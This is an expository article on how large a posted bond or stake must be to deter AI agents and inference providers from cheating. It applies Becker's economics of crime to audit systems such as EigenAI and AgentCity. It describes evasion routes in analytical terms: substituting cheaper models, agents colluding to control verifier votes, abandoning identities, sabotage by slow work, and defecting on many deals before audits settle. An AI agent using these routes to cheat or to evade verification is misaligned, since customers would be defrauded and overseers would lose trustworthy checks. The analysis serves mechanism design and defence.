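# Detection probability and the size of collateral needed to deter AI agents from defecting

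## Bonds for AI agents and the idea of an expected penalty

A bond for an AI agent is a sum of money that someone locks up before the agent starts work and loses if the agent is caught cheating. An AI agent is software, built on an AI model, that carries out tasks with little step-by-step direction. Some agents now sell their services to people or to other agents. The person or firm that runs the agent, called its operator, usually supplies the money. The bond is also called a stake or collateral, and blockchain engineers call its forfeiture "slashing". A bond is meant to make cheating unprofitable on average when nobody can check every piece of work. How large it has to be depends on how much the agent could gain by cheating and how likely cheating is to lead to forfeiture. Economists have studied this relation since the 1960s, at first in connection with crime.

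### A deal with room for cheating

Suppose a customer pays a provider to answer questions with a large language model. Large models cost more to run than small ones, and the customer receives only text, so the provider can pass the question to a cheaper model, return the answer under the expensive model's name and keep the difference. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but runs the 70-billion-parameter version or a compressed copy instead. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) estimates the saving at 15 to 40 per cent of the fee, based on the price gap between a contracted model and a plausible substitute. Game theorists use the term "defection" for breaking an agreement for gain, as this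 provider does.

There is evidence that some sellers deliver a different model from the one they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model offerings from three "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which tries to identify a model from the characteristics of its answers, and three more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers. Fingerprint tests give only probabilities, and the researchers picked the three resellers partly for their popularity, so the figures do not give a rate for the whole market.

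A provider can also cheat by sending only a fraction of requests to the cheaper model, so that no single reply is enough to detect the cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), by a team at TokenRhythm Technologies, studies this practice.

### Who posts the stake, who checks and who decides

A bond adds a stake, a check on the work and a way to enforce the penalty to this deal. In the arrangement that Shang and colleagues describe, the provider posts the stake, and a verifier re-runs some randomly chosen requests on the model the customer paid for. Such a check on a particular piece of work is called an audit. If the results disagree, a program on a blockchain takes some or all of the stake. The customer pays on delivery, before any audit, because holding the payment until a possible re-run would slow the service down. A provider that fails an audit therefore keeps its fee and its saving, and can lose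 only the stake.

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes one working version in detail. The service of the same name runs AI models, and its operators post their stakes through EigenLayer. EigenLayer lets people who have locked up ether to secure the Ethereum blockchain pledge the same coins as collateral for other services. The operator runs the model on a fixed type of graphics chip, signs a receipt for the request and the answer, and publishes both in encrypted form. Anyone may file a challenge within a set period. If someone does, the system draws a committee of verifiers, weighted by each one's stake. Every member re-runs the request inside a sealed part of its hardware and compares the result with the operator's, byte for byte. If at least two thirds find a match, the answer stands. Otherwise the operator forfeits stake, and the committee's answer replaces the disputed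 one.

The system's governance sets how much of the forfeited money goes to the challenger and how much to the verifiers. The rest may go to EigenLayer's treasury or be destroyed. Customers are not entitled to any of it unless they bring the challenge themselves, in which case they collect the challenger's share. Paying challengers gives outsiders a reason to look for cheating. EigenAI also has a cheaper "light audit", in which a few randomly chosen verifiers repeat a job, but nobody forfeits money through a light audit alone. It deters cheating only to the extent that it leads someone to file a full challenge.

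The byte-for-byte comparison requires identical hardware. Alves and colleagues found that 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip matched exactly, but runs on two different generations of chip never did. A verifier with the wrong chip would rule against an honest operator every time, so each request names the chip to use.

### Payment and registry standards in 2026

Shang and colleagues list two other services that use stakes, random re-runs and slashing, VeriLLM and Sertn AVS. More general tools for commerce between agents have also appeared. One is x402, a protocol that lets a program pay for data, computing or another program's work as part of an ordinary web request. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched x402 in May 2025 and later gave it to a new foundation, which the Linux Foundation (2026) opened in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Google,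 Amazon Web Services and Stripe.

Two draft standards for Ethereum cover other parts of a transaction. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes public registries where agents can list an identity, collect ratings from clients and record the results of outside checks. These checks may include validators with staked money re-running jobs, but the standard leaves the rules on slashing to each validation service. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) specifies how a neutral program holds a client's payment in escrow until an evaluator named at the start approves or rejects the work, a decision that cannot be appealed.

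Escrow of this kind resembles a bond, except that the money belongs to the client. A provider whose work the evaluator rejects loses only the fee and the effort it spent. Crapis and colleagues mention staking only as a precaution for high-value jobs, since a dishonest evaluator could approve or reject whatever it liked. None of these three standards sets the size of a provider's stake, so each service has to work that out for itself.

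### Becker's proposal

The usual starting point for working out an expected penalty is a 1968 essay by the Chicago economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in the reprint of *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to get more out of it than out of other uses of his time and resources. On this view, offenders have much the same motives as everybody else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. Only those who are convicted are punished, so the expected penalty depends on both the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment, converted into money. Raising either makes the offence less attractive. Becker defined "crime" broadly, including tax evasion and traffic violations, and his reasoning does not require the offender to break a criminal law.

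Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the economic study of punishment to Montesquieu, Cesare Beccaria and above all Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. They credit Becker with formalizing Bentham's problem and treating the probability of detection as something a society chooses.

They also explain why contract law can usually leave enforcement to the victim, who knows who broke the contract. The customer in the deal above also knows who supplied the answer, but cannot tell that anything was wrong with it. Audits exist to establish whether there was an offence at all.

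Applied to a bond, Becker's reasoning needs four quantities:

- *g*, the gain: what the agent earns by defecting beyond what it would have earned honestly. In the example it is the computing cost saved.
- *S*, the stake: the money that the agent or its operator has locked up and stands to lose.
- *p*, the detection probability: the chance that a defection ends in forfeiture.
- *q*, the false-positive rate: the chance that an honest agent loses its stake because of a mistaken finding.

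The product *pS* is the expected penalty, the average loss per defection over many defections. Under the deterrence condition, defecting is unprofitable when the expected penalty is larger than the gain. When the rules take only part of the stake, only that part counts toward the penalty. For a service like EigenAI, Shang and colleagues consider auditing one request in a hundred and taking a fifth of the stake. An operator with $1,000 locked up would then lose $200 if an audit exposed a substitution. Since one request in a hundred is audited, the expected penalty for a single substitution is $2, which is enough to deter a substitution that saves $1.50 but not one that saves $3.

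This arithmetic applies to a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome. It treats a sure loss of $2 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $200 as equally bad. Becker showed that raising the probability of detection by a given percentage deters a risk-neutral offender exactly as much as raising the penalty by the same percentage. People who dislike risk respond more to the penalty, and people who enjoy it respond more to the probability. Judges have long held, as Beccaria did, that certainty of detection deters more than severity of punishment. Becker inferred that if they are right, offenders must on balance like risk.

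The detection probability *p* is easy to overestimate, because a bond is forfeited only if somebody checks the work, recognises the defection, traces it to the right agent and carries the forfeiture through. The test in *API-TAIL* shows how often recognition alone can fail. It sends 200 requests to a provider and scores how surprising each reply would be if it had come from the advertised model. When a tenth of the replies came from a substitute, the test flagged the provider between a third of the time and every time in the four main settings, depending on the model and the form of the requests. In one of those settings, it failed completely against an older release of the advertised model. Suppose auditors apply a test of this sort to one provider in ten, that it recognises a third of the cheats, and that half of the findings survive a dispute. Then *p* is about one in sixty, a sixth of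 the audit rate.

The same experiment gives a sense of *q*. The test wrongly flagged each honest provider in at most 6.9 per cent of simulated audits. Honest providers differ in settings that they rarely document, such as how much randomness they allow in the model's choice of words, and those differences can look like substitution. A flag need not lead to forfeiture, but a service that slashed stakes based on this test alone would sometimes punish honest providers. According to Shang and colleagues, fear of such mistakes is one reason working systems take only a fraction of the stake.

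### What the rule takes for granted

Collateral deters cheating only if losing it matters to whoever controls the agent's behaviour. This is plausible in the example, since the operator who saves on computing also posted the stake. It is less obvious when an agent picks the shortcut on its own and is unaffected by its operator's losses, or when the collateral comes from outside investors. EigenLayer lets holders of ether pledge it to services that other people run, so the person who loses the money may not be the one who decided to cheat.

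The operator must also have some idea of how likely detection is. Becker said that the theory does not assume perfect knowledge or very fast calculation, but deterrence still depends on the probability the operator believes. An operator who thinks that nobody ever checks will treat the expected penalty as zero, however large the stake.

Finally, the agent must be unable to stop the forfeiture. If a blockchain program controls the stake, the operator cannot withdraw it, but people or other programs still have to establish that the agent defected, and the operator may be able to influence or obstruct them. EigenAI's design assumes that honest verifiers hold at least two thirds of the verifiers' stake. The operator may also refuse to cooperate. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, developed a method in which the provider first commits to a record of the whole computation and then has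 to prove a few randomly chosen pieces of it. With a 70-billion-parameter model, their audit had a 3 in 161 chance, just under 2 per cent, of picking one particular false step. If that step is picked, the provider can decline to answer. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for declining to whoever deploys the system, and without one the provider can avoid the forfeiture even when the audit picks the false step.

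### Bonds and fines

Becker wrote mainly about punishments that follow a conviction. A bond is already in custody when the agent starts work, whereas a fine is a debt that arises only after a conviction. Somebody then has to locate the offender and the offender's assets, and seize the assets if the offender will not pay. Polinsky and Shavell therefore treat a person's wealth as the upper limit on any fine and count the cost of collecting the fine as a cost of enforcement.

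The difference matters a great deal when sellers are hard to find. Of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 belonged to individuals who gave no transparent information about their identity, and four had shut down by the time the study appeared. Software agents can be even harder to find. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can abandon its online identity after cheating and return under a new one. If a new identity is cheap and a good reputation is quick to rebuild, the threat of a bad reputation deters much less. A good reputation may even increase the danger, because it attracts more business and so puts more money within the agent's reach. A stake posted in advance remains even if the agent abandons its identity.

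A bond costs honest agents money, which a fine ordinarily does not. A firm that never breaks the rules pays no fines, barring mistakes, but it must still lock up its stake and forgo whatever the money could have earned. Staked ether yielded between 4.7 and 7.4 per cent a year in the data that Shang and colleagues used, so immobilising $1,000 would cost roughly $47 to $74 a year. Gatta and colleagues include the same cost in their model, where a larger stake makes cheating less attractive but also makes honest work less profitable. A workable bond must therefore meet a participation condition as well as the deterrence condition, meaning that an honest agent must still come out ahead after paying for the capital and bearing the risk of wrongful forfeiture.

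A court can also set a fine after learning how much the offender made. But whoever sets a bond must choose the amount before the work begins, by estimating how much the agent would earn by defecting and how often it would lose the bond if it did.

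## The smallest stake that deters

The smallest stake that deters an agent is the one at which it expects to profit no more from defecting than from honest work. The agent collects its ordinary earnings either way, so this stake *S* depends only on the gain from defecting *g*, the detection probability *p*, and whether the agent keeps the gain after forfeiting its stake.

### Keeping or losing the gain

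A provider that substitutes a cheaper model keeps its saving even when an audit exposes it. It loses *S* with probability *p*, so its expected profit from defecting is *g* − *pS*. This is negative when

*S* > *g*/*p*.

Other gains can be reversed. An agent that overcharges a customer by $3 may have to refund the $3 as well as lose its stake. It then keeps *g* only if it escapes detection, and its expected profit is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pS*. Defecting is unprofitable when

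*S* > *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

The two thresholds differ by exactly *g*. If the detection probability is 0.5, the agent that gains $3 needs a stake above $6 when it keeps the money and above $3 when it has to refund it. If the probability is 0.01, the thresholds are $300 and $297, so the distinction hardly matters.

Cochinescu (2026), in *ECO/CPO-DAG*, derives both conditions for a supply-chain system in which companies sign claims about goods and can lose a stake if their claims contradict each other. Supply-chain fraud is often complete before anyone notices, with the counterfeit part installed and the payment cleared, so Cochinescu recommends *g*/*p* as the cautious basis for setting stakes.

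Alves and colleagues use both conditions for EigenAI without distinguishing them. In the text, they subtract the gain when a challenge succeeds, but the caption to their payoff diagram gives the threshold for an operator that keeps it. They say cheating loses money at "any reasonable challenge probability", but they do not estimate that probability. A stake of 500 times the gain deters an operator that keeps its gains only if it expects more than one in 500 of its false results to be successfully challenged.

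Both conditions assume that honest agents never lose their stakes. If they sometimes do, deterrence depends on the detection probability minus the false-positive rate. With 7.7 per cent detection and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (2026) puts the minimum stake at 36.8 times the gain, compared with about 13 times with no false positives.

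### Why the gain is divided by the detection probability

The factor 1/*p* is called the multiplier. If an agent defects on every deal until it loses its stake, the chance that it loses the stake on its *n*th defection is (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹*p*, and the average value of *n* is 1/*p*. At a detection probability of 0.01, the agent defects 100 times on average for each stake it loses, so the stake must be worth more than 100 gains to deter it. If detection reverses the last gain, the agent keeps only 99 of them, which is why the threshold is smaller in that case.

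Individual agents can do much better or worse than the average. At the same detection probability, about half would lose the stake by their 69th defection, but more than a third would still have it after 100. A risk-neutral agent ignores this spread.

### What goes into the detection probability

Checking, recognition, attribution and enforcement all have to succeed in turn, so *p* is the product of four probabilities. Suppose that auditors check a fifth of all deals. When they check a deal that involved a defection, they recognise it 60 per cent of the time. They trace 80 per cent of the defections they recognise to the right agent, and 90 per cent of those cases end in forfeiture. Then

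*p* = 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.086,

and the multiplier is about 11.6. A defection worth $3 requires a stake of about $35. Somebody who mistook the audit rate for the detection probability would multiply by five and ask for $15. The expected penalty would then be about $1.30, less than half of the gain.

Each figure in the product has to be measured among the cases that passed the previous step. For example, auditors may find blatant defections easier to attribute than subtle ones, so an attribution rate taken from all known defections could be wrong for the ones that audits detect.

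Because *p* is a product, improving any one factor can raise it only so far. Auditing every deal would cost five times as much and raise *p* to 0.43, for a multiplier of 2.3. Raising *p* further would require better recognition, attribution or enforcement. Increasing the recognition rate from 60 to 90 per cent would reduce the multiplier from 11.6 to 7.7 with no extra audits.

The weakest step in detection differs between systems. EigenAI's byte-for-byte comparison is almost certain to recognize a wrong result once honest verifiers repeat the job, so its detection probability depends mainly on whether anyone files a challenge. In Cochinescu's system, the weakest step is attribution. If a sender and a receiver report different quantities, their claims alone don't show who lied, so the dispute goes to outside adjudication. A company automatically forfeits its stake only if its own claims conflict,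 for instance if it reports more output than input. A company that lies consistently therefore has a detection probability of zero under this system.

Detection must also happen in time. A contradiction can lead to forfeiture only while observers still hold both claims, so Cochinescu counts only what they detect before the system discards its old records. Similarly, if an operator can withdraw its stake, anything discovered after the withdrawal adds nothing to *p*.

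### Multiplying the harm or the gain

Lawyers know the multiplier from punitive damages, which American courts can order a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that deterrence ordinarily justifies such damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and that the total payment should then equal the harm divided by the probability of liability. In an example from Craswell (1999), *Deterrence and Damages*, a violation with a 25 per cent chance of punishment would carry a penalty of four times the harm.

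This rule multiplies the victim's loss, whereas the deterrence condition for a bond multiplies the offender's gain, because the two have different purposes. Damages based on harm make a firm bear the average cost of what it does, so that it causes harm only when avoiding it would cost more. Craswell imagines a firm with a 1 per cent risk of a toxic leak that would do $6 million of damage. The firm could change its operations to reduce the damage from a leak to $5 million, a change worth $10,000 to society. If the firm has only a 25 per cent chance of being liable, the change saves it just $2,500 in expected damages. Multiplying the damages by four brings the saving back to $10,000. If the change would cost $12,000, the firm will leave its operations as they are and pay for any leaks, which on this theory is the right outcome.

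A customer who has paid for a particular model usually wants the provider to keep the agreement, whether or not breaking it would be efficient. Suppose a substitution saves the provider $3 and costs the customer $1. At a detection probability of 0.086, a stake based on the customer's harm would be $11.60. The expected penalty would be $1, less than the $3 saved, so the provider would keep substituting. Deterring it would take a stake based on its gain, about $35. If the substitution did $50 of harm instead, the harm-based stake would be about $580, far more than deterrence required.

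Craswell explains that if the law sets a clear standard and courts apply it without error, any penalty above a minimum will secure compliance. Even an infinite penalty would do no harm, because those who comply never pay it. When people who comply still risk liability, higher penalties push them into excessive precautions, so the amount has to be right. "Run the model you advertised" is a clear standard, but the tests described above sometimes flag honest providers, so whoever sets the bond cannot just choose an enormous figure.

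Craswell's main argument is that the multiplier is often unnecessary in law, because courts are less likely to punish people who behave better. Suppose that the change in operations also reduces the firm's chance of liability from 25 to 10 per cent. Without a multiplier, its expected damages then fall from $15,000 to $5,000, which already gives it the correct $10,000 incentive. Multiplying all damages by four would raise the incentive to $40,000, which is too much.

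When detection probability varies, the most profitable defection is not always the hardest to deter with a bond. A crude substitution that saves $3 and has a detection probability of 0.3 requires a stake of $10, while a subtle one that saves $1 and has a detection probability of 0.02 requires $50. If the agent can choose between them, the stake has to cover the highest *g*/*p* among its options, and the agent may be able to raise that ratio by spending money on concealment.

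### Several observers and colluding agents

Additional observers make detection more likely. If each of *h* observers independently notices a defection with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ʰ. Ten observers who each notice a tenth of defections will together notice about 65 per cent of them, and 22 will notice about 90 per cent. Adding observers improves only auditing and recognition. If attribution and enforcement still succeed at the 80 and 90 per cent rates used earlier, no number of observers can raise the overall probability above 0.72.

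The formula fails if the observers are not independent. Observers who run identical checks on identical data all notice a defection or all miss it, so a hundred of them are no better than one. Cochinescu avoids this by having each observer check a separate random sample of claims, and counts only observers who hold both of the contradictory claims. The system may also attract fewer observers than its designers assumed. Monitoring costs money, but only the first observer to report a contradiction gets the reward, so observers have reason to leave the work to others.

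Collusion can make deterrence easier or harder. If *k* companies falsify one event together, share one gain equally and each lose a full stake on detection, a stake of *g*/(*kp*) is enough to deter each of them. With a gain of $100 and a detection probability of 0.1, deterring a lone cheat takes a stake of $1,000, while deterring five partners takes $200 from each. Larger groups may also be more likely to be exposed. *TEE-BFT* (2025), which models conspiracies among data-centre providers, gives each member an independent chance of exposing the group. At 5 per cent per member, the chance of exposure is 14 per cent for a group of three and 40 per cent for a group of ten. Some of this risk arises before the group acts, because the organisers have to approach possible members.

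Cochinescu regards colluders who shield one another as more dangerous. If eight of the ten observers in the earlier example agree to stay silent, the chance that anyone reports the defection falls from 65 to 19 per cent, and the multiplier rises from 1.5 to 5.3. EigenAI's last resort against a corrupt committee of verifiers is for people who have staked through EigenLayer to adopt a version of the ledger that reverses the false result and penalises the verifiers, but many of them would have to coordinate.

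### The coalition-adjusted stake in AgentCity

Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, work through a case with both redundant checking and collusion. AgentCity is a design for a blockchain-based economy in which agents with different owners divide up large jobs. It can check a task by comparing cryptographic fingerprints (hashes) of the data, having three agents do the same task and requiring two to agree, or asking a human reviewer. Ruan and Zhang assume, rather than measure, a detection probability for each combination of check and attack.

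| Type of cheating | Hash check | Three agents, two must agree | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering a different output | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Correct format but subtly wrong meaning | about 0 | 0.33–0.67 | 0.70–0.90 |
| Manipulating the use of computing resources | about 0 | about 0 | 0.20–0.40 |
| Working slowly on purpose | about 0 | 0.67 | 0.90 or more |

When an attack's detection probability is zero, *g*/*p* has no finite value and no stake deters it. Ruan and Zhang leave such attacks to other defences, such as limits on how much an agent can do in a given time.

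Ruan and Zhang's main calculation concerns subtle errors of meaning when three agents check each other. They assume that an honest agent notices such an error half the time. With no colluders, the chance that at least one of the three notices is 0.875. With one colluder it is 0.75. Two colluders control the vote, so the chance of detection falls to zero. If each agent has a 12 per cent chance of being willing to collude, the average chance of detection is 0.805. AgentCity takes 33 per cent of the stake after a finding, so the required stake is the gain divided by 0.805 × 0.33, or 3.76 times the gain. They assume that in the worst case a cheat could capture the whole value of a mission. A $100,000 mission then requires a stake of $376,259, which they recommend tripling as a safety margin.

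The result depends heavily on the checkers being independent. Agents built on the same language model are likely to miss the same errors. If their judgments were perfectly correlated, the average detection probability would fall to 0.48 and the required stake would rise to $631,145. Using five agents instead of three would lower the stake to $324,293, and three agents would have to collude to control the vote. Running the checks would cost 1.67 times as much.

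The calculation probably makes the stake too small, for two reasons. First, it counts an error as detected if a single honest agent notices, although the system accepts any output that two of the three agents approve. If two agents must notice, average detection is about 0.41 and the required stake is about 7.4 times the gain. Second, it uses average detection, which suits an agent that decides to cheat without knowing who its fellow checkers will be. Two colluders who know they hold the majority face no risk of detection, so a stake based on the average does not deter them.

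The stakes in AgentCity's prototype are far below these levels. The smallest is worth about 38 cents, and Ruan and Zhang calculate that it would deter only defections worth less than about 10 cents. They describe the prototype values as illustrations of the mechanism.

### One stake behind many deals

The deterrence condition for a single deal also works for a series of deals, provided that the agent loses its whole stake at the first detection and has to stop. It can fail when the same stake covers many deals at once. An agent with *n* open deals can defect on all of them before the results of any audit arrive, gaining *ng* and risking *S* only once. If auditors detect each defection independently, the agent loses its stake with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the condition for an agent that keeps its gains becomes

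*S* > *ng*/(1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ).

At a detection probability of 0.01, deterring defection on one deal requires a stake of 100 times the gain from defecting on it. Ten simultaneous deals require a stake of about 105 times that gain, and a hundred require 158 times. With a thousand deals, at least one defection is practically certain to be detected, but defecting on all of them yields 1,000 times the gain, so the stake must exceed that amount no matter how much auditing is added.

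Designs differ in whether they account for the combined gain from several defections. AgentCity locks a separate stake for each task. Cochinescu scales the stake to the largest single transaction a company can report, which may be too little if the company falsifies many transactions together. In EigenLayer, the same ether can back several services, so anyone sizing the stake would have to add up the gains from cheating on all of them.

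Inference services may be especially vulnerable to cheating because they handle many small requests. Shang and colleagues assume that such services settle forfeitures once a day. If substitution saves a quarter of the fee, a provider that cheats on 10,000 requests between settlements gains the equivalent of 2,500 fees. A stake worth 1,000 fees could not deter this even if detection were certain.

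### Taking only part of the stake

If a service takes a fraction *f* of the stake after each failed audit, the condition for deterring cheating in a single deal becomes *pfS* ≥ *g*. Shang and colleagues show that a stake can meet this condition at the start and still fail to deter over a long relationship, because each forfeiture shrinks the stake and hence the next penalty, while the gain from cheating stays the same.

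In the earlier example, one request in a hundred is audited and a failed audit forfeits a fifth of the stake. If a substitution saves $3, a stake of $1,500 gives an expected penalty of exactly $3. After one failed audit, the stake falls to $1,200 and the expected penalty to $2.40. After a second, the expected penalty is $1.92. Every substitution after the first forfeiture is therefore profitable on average.

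The correction comes from adding up the gains and penalties over time. Shang and colleagues give each future round a weight that shrinks by a factor *δ* per round, which mainly represents the chance that the operator will still be in the service. A provider that cheats in every round gains *g*/(1 − *δ*) in total. Its stake shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − *pf* per round, so its total expected penalty is *pfS*/(1 − *δ* + *δpf*). Cheating in every round is unprofitable or breaks even only if

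*pfS* ≥ *g*(1 + *δpf*/(1 − *δ*)).

With *δ* = 0.95 and the audit and forfeiture rates above, the factor in brackets is 1.038, and the stake has to rise from $1,500 to $1,557. With *δ* = 0.99, the factor is 1.198 and the stake has to be $1,797. The required stake grows without limit as *δ* approaches 1, because an operator that stays longer has more time to profit from its reduced stake. Expelling operators whose stakes fall too low makes little difference, because at the thresholds that Shang and colleagues consider, expulsion would take between 9 and 44 failed audits.

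They use values of *δ* from 0.92 to 0.98, but they also estimate that 0.5 to 1.5 per cent of operators leave each day, which implies a *δ* of roughly 0.985 to 0.995 for daily rounds. The correction would then be 13 to 39 per cent, so it may matter more than the 1.038 example suggests.

Shang and colleagues apply the analysis to three services that pass the single-round test. They calculate that, at *δ* = 0.95, a persistent cheat would earn 5.4 to 8.2 per cent more than an honest operator at EigenAI, 2.6 to 3.9 per cent more at VeriLLM and 1.5 to 2.5 per cent more at Sertn.

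These percentages are hard to reconcile with the rest of their paper. The formula behind them assumes that each operator starts with the minimum stake for a single round. For rates like EigenAI's and a saving of a quarter of the fee, the corrected inequality requires a stake of about 130 times the fee per request, but the paper puts actual stakes at 1,000 to 10,000 times the fee. In their model, an operator with a stake that large would lose money by cheating constantly. Even with the minimum stake, the formula gives an extra profit of about 0.9 per cent at those rates, not 5 per cent or more. The inequality is sound, but the calculation does not show that cheating is currently profitable at any of the three services.

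Taking the whole stake at the first detection would close the gap, since the cheat would also lose all its future business. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, this left strategic cheats 84 to 87 per cent worse off than honest operators. However, one mistaken audit would ruin an honest operator. Requiring operators to restore the stake to its original level before they accept more work would also close the gap, because it would keep the expected penalty constant.

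Shang and colleagues instead propose combining three measures. The service audits an operator more often after suspicious behaviour, takes a larger fraction of the stake from operators with bad records, and keeps the stake at risk for a time after an operator asks to withdraw it. In their simulations, steady cheating still earned about 2.9 per cent extra when the basic forfeiture was 20 per cent of the stake, but nothing extra when it was 30 per cent. The combination also limits how large the required stake can grow. At *δ* = 0.995 and rates like EigenAI's, the minimum stake is about 100 times the fee per request, compared with 175 times under a fixed audit rate and a fixed fraction.

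## Why theory favours large penalties and rare checks

The deterrence condition sets a minimum for the expected penalty *pS*, so a small stake with frequent audits can deter as well as a large stake with rare ones. Audits cost money and raising a penalty costs very little, so Becker's reasoning favours the large stake.

### Replacing audits with larger penalties

Suppose that 10,000 agents each do one job a day in a marketplace, and each has its own stake. An agent gains $3 by defecting, an audit costs 50 cents, and every audited defection ends in forfeiture, so the detection probability equals the audit rate. The marketplace can then set the expected penalty at $3, the point where defection stops paying, in any of these ways:

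| Audit rate | Stake per agent | Audits per day | Daily cost of audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30 | 1,000 | $500 |
| 5% | $60 | 500 | $250 |
| 1% | $300 | 100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $3,000 | 10 | $5 |
| 0.01% | $30,000 | 1 | $0.50 |

A risk-neutral agent has the same incentive to behave in every row. Halving the audit rate and doubling the stake therefore halves the cost of auditing without increasing defections, and the marketplace can repeat this step indefinitely.

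Becker made this argument about fines, which cost society almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting them, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. The economist David Friedman, in *The Case Against Efficient Punishment*, contrasts this with prison, which takes away the prisoner's freedom and leaves taxpayers to fund the prison. If offenders respond only to the expected fine, and catching them is expensive, the cheapest policy is to catch very few offenders and fine them enormous amounts. Becker thought the same logic helped explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished criminals severely but caught few of them. Voters could see the cost of more policemen and judges, while harsher sentences seemed to cost nothing.

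Polinsky and Shavell (1984) prove in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that the best fine for risk-neutral offenders is their entire wealth, the most they can pay. Take someone with $10,000 who faces a 10 per cent chance of a $2,000 fine. Raising the fine to $10,000 and lowering the probability to 2 per cent leaves the expected fine at $200. The number of offences stays the same and the authorities spend less on catching people, so the original policy was not the best. The same reasoning rules out every fine below the offender's entire wealth.

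In their later survey, Polinsky and Shavell recommend raising penalties and checking somewhat less often. They note that most American parking fines were below $50 and that the usual penalty for underpaying income tax was about 20 per cent of the shortfall. The authorities could double such fines and check less often without weakening deterrence.

A forfeited stake is also close to a pure transfer. Even if the system destroys the coins, holders of the remaining coins gain because those coins become slightly scarcer. But honest agents have to post the larger stake too, and locking up capital is costly. In the table, reducing the audit rate from 10 to 1 per cent saves $450 a day and requires an extra $270 from each agent. The next tenfold reduction saves only $45 a day and requires an extra $2,700. After that, at most $5 a day is left to save, so any cost that grows with the stake, however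 small per dollar, will eventually exceed the saving.

### Risk-averse offenders

Becker believed that risk aversion strengthened his case, because people who dislike risk respond more to the penalty than to the probability of being caught, which would let the authorities check even less often. However, he measured society's loss in income, which leaves out the burden of living with the risk. Polinsky and Shavell counted that burden in a 1979 paper and found that the best fine could then be below the maximum.

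The burden of risk falls on people who offend despite the penalty. Polinsky and Shavell considered acts that are sometimes worth doing, such as breaking a contract when keeping it would be wasteful. Kaplow's *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) extended the result to acts that never do more good than harm. Even for these acts, deterring everyone may be too expensive, so some people will still offend and bear the risk of a fine.

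In one of Kaplow's examples, with his units read as thousands of dollars, everyone has $12,000 and can commit an act that does $1,000 of harm. Nine tenths of them would gain $100 from it and the rest would gain $1,000. The best policy deters only the first group, with a fine of $9,840 and a detection probability of about 0.6 per cent. The expected fine is $59, but these people are risk-averse and dislike the risk of being fined as much as a certain loss of $100. Each undeterred offender therefore bears an extra $41 cost from the risk, which nobody else receives.

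The largest feasible fine in this example is about $11,900. With that fine, the probability of detection could fall to 0.44 per cent, but the cost of the risk would rise to about $48 per offender. Across the population, the saving on enforcement would be only about half the added cost of risk.

The result holds only if some people are not deterred. In another of Kaplow's examples, enforcement is cheap enough to deter everyone, and the maximum fine is again the best because nobody pays it. Polinsky and Shavell reach a similar conclusion for rules that punish only people who fall below a set standard, since those who comply face no risk. Mistaken convictions would expose innocent people to that risk, and the innocent usually far outnumber the guilty.

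This objection matters little when both the agent and its operator are risk-neutral. A large company running thousands of agents can treat occasional forfeitures as a running cost, but someone who has staked most of their savings on one agent cannot. A service has reason to prefer smaller stakes and more audits for such individuals, particularly if its audits are sometimes wrong.

The result also changes if offenders like risk, as Becker inferred that many do. Doubling the fine then does not make up for halving the probability of detection, so the authorities have to keep checking at a substantial rate.

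### Marginal deterrence

A penalty can affect which offence people commit as well as whether they offend. If every offence carries the maximum penalty, someone who will offend anyway has no reason to choose a less harmful offence. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, gives the example of a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 and so might as well take $5,000. He called the effect of the extra penalty for a worse offence "marginal deterrence".

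This problem does not depend on attitudes to risk, and it applies directly to bonds. Suppose an agent can gain $3 by using a cheaper model or $5 by inventing an answer without running any model. In either case, the detection probability is 1 per cent and an agent that is caught loses its whole $250 stake. The expected penalty is $2.50, so the agent expects to make $0.50 from using the cheaper model and $2.50 from inventing the answer. If the service took only $40 for using the cheaper model, the agent would expect to make $2.60 from that and would choose it over inventing the answer, which is more harmful.

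The multiplier also applies to the difference between the two penalties. The worse defection is worth $2 more to the agent, so the penalties have to differ by more than $2 divided by 0.01, or $200. A service that detects cheating less often has to space its penalties more widely. A stake above $500 would deter both defections without graduated penalties, but a service cannot always obtain a stake large enough for every possible gain.

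Reducing the penalty for the lesser offence also leads some agents to commit it who otherwise wouldn't. An agent that could gain only $2 from the cheaper model would have behaved honestly when it stood to lose $250, but will cheat when it stands to lose $40. Polinsky and Shavell analyse this trade-off in a model where each person can choose between a more and a less harmful act, and find that the expected fine for the lesser act should be below the harm it does. Lowering the fine below that level encourages some extra minor offences but also draws some people away from the major one, and for small reductions the benefit of the second effect outweighs the harm of the first.

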